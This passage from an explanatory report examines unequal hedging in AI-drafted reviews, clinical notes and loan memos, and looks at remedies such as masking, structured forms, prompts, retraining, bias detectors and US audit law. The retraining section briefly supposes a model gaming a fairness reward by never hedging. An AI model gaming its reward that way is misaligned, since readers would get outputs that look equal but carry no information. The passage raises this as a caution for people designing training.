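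Masking works less well for clinical notes. The model needs the patient's sex and age because they affect the diagnosis. An ambient scribe also works from the patient's own speech, which can reveal a dialect even after the tool removes the name.

Restoring the pronouns can also introduce mistakes. "They are" has to become "she is". If "they" means her clients in "they praised the candidate", a careless replacement could produce "she praised the candidate". Using a marker instead of "they", one that appears nowhere else in the text, prevents most of these errors.

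Masking doesn't remove hedges already in the notes, and the model may copy them. The manager also knows whose review it is when editing the draft. But a loan officer often doesn't know the applicant, so a bank could keep the name hidden until the officer has finished editing the memo.

### Asking for the same evidence about everyone

A structured form can reduce differences in the manager's notes. The manager answers the same questions about each employee before the model drafts anything.

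| Question | Emily | Greg |
|---|---|---|
| What did they complete? | Billing migration, two weeks early | Payroll upgrade, on time |
| How do you know? | Read the project log | Attended the weekly meetings |
| What have they not yet done? | Managed staff | Managed staff |

The last question gives the model the same reason to write "probably ready to lead" about both people. Without it, the manager might have mentioned the lack of management experience only for Emily. The second question shows which hedges are warranted, because a project log is good evidence of a completion date but poor evidence of how someone treats colleagues.

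The evidence for forms is limited. One orthopaedic program's standardized letters lacked the small racial and gender differences found in its traditional ones. But standardized letters leave less room for free text, so the differences may have disappeared because the letters contained much less detail. Orthopaedic surgeons also inflated their ratings on such forms, so a form that collects facts is likely to be more useful than one that collects ratings.

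A form also can't supply evidence that the manager doesn't have. If Emily's manager has rarely seen her work, honest answers will contain little detail. At least the company will then know this before promotion decisions are due and can ask someone who has worked with her.

### Instructions to be fair

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Veldanda tested two such instructions on Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, the two models with the largest overall differences in his main experiment. The first was to ignore all personal characteristics and reason only from objective facts. The second was to give equally detailed and respectful explanations regardless of the person's background. Both models explained all 80 scenarios again under each instruction.

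Of 32 comparisons with the original results, 6 showed a significant improvement, none of them in hedging. Two were in the number of reasons GPT-OSS gave, where the average gap within a pair fell from 4.2 to about 3.2 under either instruction. Some gaps grew, though not significantly. For example, when Qwen3 was told to ignore personal characteristics, the average difference in length rose from 74 words to 101.

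The other four improvements were in a score for how much an explanation changes when the model has to justify the opposite decision, and the gaps in this score fell by 78% to 95%. This could be bad news, as Veldanda acknowledges, because a model would also have a small gap if it gave everyone the same generic explanation, which wouldn't help applicants.

Veldanda suggests that differences in style come from training, so instructions can't remove them. The results are weak support for this, because the test again used absolute differences, which include ordinary variation in wording. Suppose a model's signed differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model hedges more about women by 0.5 on average. The average absolute difference is then:

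√(2/π) × e^(−0.125) + 0.5 × 0.383 ≈ 0.90

Even if an instruction removed the bias completely, this average would fall only to √(2/π), or about 0.80. With 80 scenarios in each condition, a test would detect a drop that small only about one time in four, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. The instructions might therefore have removed a substantial bias without producing a significant result, or they might equally have done nothing.

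A more specific instruction might work better, such as "Hedge only where the notes give a reason for doubt, and state the reason." Models would probably follow it imperfectly, as they did when Yona and colleagues told them to hedge if uncertain.

### Retraining the model

Veldanda proposes two fixes but tests neither. One is to train the model further on pairs of explanations that treat two groups alike, and the other is to reward equal treatment during training on human feedback. No one appears to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 of a model trained to hedge equally about different groups.

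The closest work is Liu, Caciularu and colleagues' method, which turns a model's confidence scores into hedges in a separate step. If that step receives only the score and the claim, without the person's name, it can't hedge more about one group at the same level of confidence. But the scores could still be lower for one group. The method also concerns a model's confidence in its own answers, whereas the hedges in a performance review should reflect the strength of the manager's evidence.

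Retraining could easily have the wrong effect, because a model rewarded only for hedging equally could earn the full reward by never hedging. The reward would also need to cover accuracy, for example by penalizing firm statements based on secondhand evidence. In the hiring study of alignment, instruction training increased the effect of race, gender and disability, so more training doesn't necessarily make a model fairer.

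Most employers can't retrain a commercial model, but they can choose a different one. Veldanda considers this the most effective step available and recommends GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B over Qwen3 and GPT-OSS. However, he ranks models by how consistently they explain decisions, so an employer would still need to audit them for unequal hedging using signed differences.

### Software that detects biased wording

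After the model writes a draft, a second program can flag doubtful or biased phrases for a person to review. The best evidence on such detectors comes from clinical notes and covers stigmatizing language in general, not just doubt.

Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, collected 1,015 excerpts from obstetric notes at Mount Sinai in New York and 275 from notes in many specialties at a Boston hospital. Each excerpt contained one of 55 listed words, such as "unwilling" or "pleasant". Three annotators with clinical expertise labeled the excerpts as stigmatizing, privileging (favorable to the patient) or neutral. The researchers compared models fine-tuned (trained further) on labeled New York excerpts with models that received only a prompt. The table shows the models' F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

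| Detector | New York obstetric notes | Boston notes, many specialties |
|---|---|---|
| GatorTron, fine-tuned, with the listed word pointed out | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| GatorTron, fine-tuned on the excerpt alone | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Med42-70B, optimized prompt with examples | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompt with the listed word pointed out | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, basic prompt | 0.34 | 0.35 |

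The best detector's score fell by 31% on the Boston notes. (The paper gives 44%, apparently the drop divided by the lower score.) When the researchers instead trained on the Boston notes and tested on the New York ones, the score fell by 11%, from 0.80 to 0.71.

Landi and colleagues conclude that differences between specialties matter more than differences between hospitals. A word can change meaning between specialties, as when "difficult" describes a delivery in obstetrics and a patient in an emergency department. But both tests changed the hospital and the specialty together, so they can't separate the two effects. Words missing from the detector's training data are also a simpler explanation for part of the drop. Thirteen of the 55 words never appeared in the obstetric notes, and the Boston sample had five excerpts for each word, so at least 65 of the 275 Boston excerpts contained a missing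 word.

The advice in the paper's title also has weaker support outside the original department. Fine-tuning beat the best prompt by 0.09 on the New York notes but by only 0.06 on the Boston notes, where the confidence intervals overlapped. The prompted models date from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest 2026 models may do considerably better.

*Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* gives more encouraging figures for prompts. It used 5,043 sentences from the same Boston hospital, chosen because each contained a potentially stigmatizing expression. The best prompt named the expression and described five kinds of stigmatizing language, including disbelief. The last row of the table is a calculated baseline.

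| Detector | Labeled examples | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, prompt only | 0 | 83.5% | 0.86 |
| Llama 3, prompt with examples | 32 | 87.7% | 0.90 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 3,543 | 94.5% | 0.93 |
| Flagging every sentence | 0 | 64% | 0.78 |

A model prompted with 32 labeled sentences scored nearly as well as one fine-tuned on more than 100 times as many. But the scores overstate performance, because 64% of the sentences were stigmatizing and a program that flagged every sentence would score 0.78. This is one reason the study's scores can't be compared directly with those of Landi and colleagues, who used three labels and had fewer stigmatizing excerpts. The study also has no results from a second hospital.

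A larger share of alerts would be false in a department with less stigmatizing language. The published results imply that the Llama 3 detector caught 94% of the stigmatizing sentences but also flagged about 27% of the harmless ones. In Landi and colleagues' obstetric sample, only about a fifth of the excerpts were stigmatizing. If the error rates stayed the same there, the detector would correctly flag 19 of every 100 excerpts and wrongly flag 21, so about half of its alerts would be false. For the fine-tuned detector, a little over a quarter would be false.

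A detector can also treat groups unequally. The fine-tuned models in the 2025 study caught a larger share of stigmatizing sentences for some groups than for others. The difference averaged 3.7 percentage points between men and women, and was up to 4.6 points for racial groups and 7.7 for age groups. The prompted models' average gaps were no more than 1.3 points. These are absolute differences, so they don't show for which groups the models missed more. If a detector missed more disbelief in notes about Black patients, clinicians would correct more of it in notes about everyone else, and the racial gap in disbelief could grow.

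The detectors' largest limitation for unequal doubt is that they were trained to find stigmatizing language in general. The 2025 study cites an analysis of 754 notes in which disbelief made up only 5.3% of the stigmatizing language, so a detector could miss all the disbelief and still find nearly 95% of that language. Before buying a detector, a hospital should ask for its error rates on doubt alone, measured on the hospital's own notes and separately for each group of patients.

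Even a good detector only finds the phrase, and someone still has to decide what should replace it. When Huang and colleagues had models rewrite stigmatizing clinical notes, the rewriting protected treatment decisions less well than having the model reason at length.

### Asking the editor for a reason

A more direct check is to have the drafting tool highlight each hedge about the person and ask the editor which fact supports it. The editor can add the fact, remove the hedge or find out more. These invented sentences show the possible results.

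| Draft | Editor's reason | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| "She may be ready to lead a team." | She has never managed anyone. | "She has not managed anyone yet, but she trained four new colleagues well." |
| "She appears to have finished the migration early." | None. The project log gives the date. | "She finished the migration two weeks early." |
| "He apparently takes his pills." | The refill record shows a gap in May. | "He reports taking his pills daily. The pharmacy has no refill for May." |

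The final versions are more useful to the reader than the drafts, and two of the three still express doubt. They also help the person described, because a stated reason can be checked. The patient might explain that he bought his pills elsewhere in May, whereas he couldn't respond to the word "apparently" alone.

The check should cover the editor's changes as well as the model's draft. At Irvine, clinicians added nearly every "apparently," so a tool that checked only the draft would have missed almost all of them.

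No published study appears to have tested how such prompts affect hedging, and they could fail in several ways. Busy editors may click through them, or choose "limited contact" every time because it is always available. A manager who doubts Emily without good grounds may find a plausible reason when the tool requires one. An organization could look for these problems by sampling the stated reasons and checking them against the evidence in the file, as it would when auditing live documents.

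The prompts also take time. Suppose each takes 10 seconds. A 300-word review with 1.5 hedges per 100 words would trigger four or five prompts, which would take less than a minute. A doctor who signs twenty 400-word notes a day, with 3 hedges per 100 words, would get 240 prompts, which would take 40 minutes. Many doctors adopt AI scribes to save time, so they would probably switch the prompts off. A clinic could limit the prompts to doubts about the patient's honesty or reliability, which are much rarer than hedges about a diagnosis.

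Prompts about hedges also leave confident claims unchecked, so the tool should pick some of those claims at random and prompt the manager to explain how they know each one is true.

### The case against removing hedges

The main objection to these measures is that many hedges are accurate. If an organization tells people to avoid them, its evaluations will sound more certain without having better evidence behind them, and readers will lose a way of telling strong candidates from weak ones.

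An invented example shows who this would harm. A residency program receives letters about 100 men and 100 women, and 20 in each group are weak applicants. Referees express doubt about 16 of the 20 weak applicants in each group. They also express doubt about 8 of the 80 strong men and 16 of the 80 strong women, so they doubt strong women twice as often as strong men.

| Letters | Chance that a hedged applicant is weak | Chance that an unhedged applicant is weak |
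|---|---|---|
| Men, current letters | 16 of 24 (67%) | 4 of 76 (5%) |
| Women, current letters | 16 of 32 (50%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Either group, with all hedges removed | No hedged letters | 20 of 100 (20%) |

Unequal doubt harms the 16 strong women with hedged letters. It also makes a hedge about a woman less informative, since only half of the women with hedged letters are weak. Removing every hedge would help those 16 but hurt the other 64 strong women, whose chance of being weak, judged from their letters, would rise from 6% to 20%. The program would also have to rely more on other information, such as exam scores or the reputation of the applicant's school, which can disadvantage some groups too.

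AI drafting may already be pushing letters in this direction, since readers in Snedegar and colleagues' comparison scored ChatGPT's letters almost the same for weaker and stronger applicants. A professor who deletes such a draft's few remaining hedges would leave the program with almost no information for judging the applicant.

In medicine, deleting "he reports" could cause physical harm, for example if it led a doctor to raise the dose for a patient who is actually missing pills.

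The best response is to require a reason for each doubt instead of banning doubt. In the example, referees would keep their hedges about the 16 weak women, giving reasons such as a failed exam, and drop any hedges about strong women that they couldn't justify. If that removed 8 of the 16 hedges about strong women, the women's letters would be exactly as informative as the men's.

This reply only partly answers the objection, because some warranted doubt is hard to put into words. An experienced surgeon, for example, may sense that a student isn't ready without being able to name an incident. A rule that requires a reason will exclude some of these judgments. But stereotypes can also influence these judgments most easily, because nobody can check them. For decisions as important as a promotion or a residency place, losing a few correct hunches seems acceptable.

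### What the law requires auditors to test

None of the three US rules most likely to apply requires anyone to test whether a tool's wording is equally certain about different groups.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force | Annual independent audit of selection or scoring rates |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Due to start January 1, 2027 | Disclosure and record-keeping |
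| US health nondiscrimination rule | In force, except parts on gender identity | No discrimination through tools that support care decisions |

New York City's law comes closest to requiring an audit of a drafting tool. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use such a tool for hiring or promotion unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates or employees.

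New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to tools that produce "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. The city's rules, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, limit this to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A tool that only writes the text of a performance review is probably not covered, but one that ends each review with "recommended for promotion" might be, if the company gives that line enough weight.

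Even then, the audit would examine selection rates, not wording. The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool recommends 40% of women and 50% of men, the women's ratio is 0.8. If it recommends 50% of each, the ratio is 1, even if the tool writes "probably" in every recommendation of a woman and in none of a man. The rules require comparisons by sex, race and ethnicity but set no minimum ratio. They normally require data from real use, so a name-swap test alone would not satisfy them unless there was too little real data.

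Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak but may improve. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York State's comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the city agency responsible had more money, more staff and a new research division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities. Stronger enforcement would lead to more audits of selection rates but would not add audits of language.

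Colorado has moved away from requiring companies to look for bias. On May 14, 2026, its governor signed SB 26-189, which replaced the state's 2024 AI Act before that law took effect. The new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also drops annual impact assessments but retains duties to disclose AI use and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

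The Colorado law may still reach more drafting tools than New York's. It covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision, and an AI-drafted loan memo could well do that without producing a score. The applicant might then learn that AI was involved, but the lender would not have to check whether the memo expressed more doubt about her than memos about other applicants did. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by xAI could delay the law's start date. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports that Illinois has postponed its draft rules on AI in employment, which mainly concerned notices to workers.

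The health rule, which implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, bars healthcare providers from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools" (McDermott Will & Emery, *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*). Providers must also take steps to identify and reduce such discrimination (The Salus Group, *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*). In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the rule that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. A June 2026 Federal Register notice lists the affected provisions, which do not include the section on decision tools, and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force.

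This is the only one of the three rules that could plausibly require an organization to look for unequal doubt, although it prescribes no test. It is unclear whether the rule covers an ambient scribe. A scribe that only writes down what the patient said looks more like a record-keeping tool, while one that drafts the assessment and plan much more plausibly supports a decision about care. If such a scribe's notes regularly hedged more about women's diagnoses than about men's with the same symptoms, and the women waited longer for tests, a patient could argue that the hospital should have found the problem.
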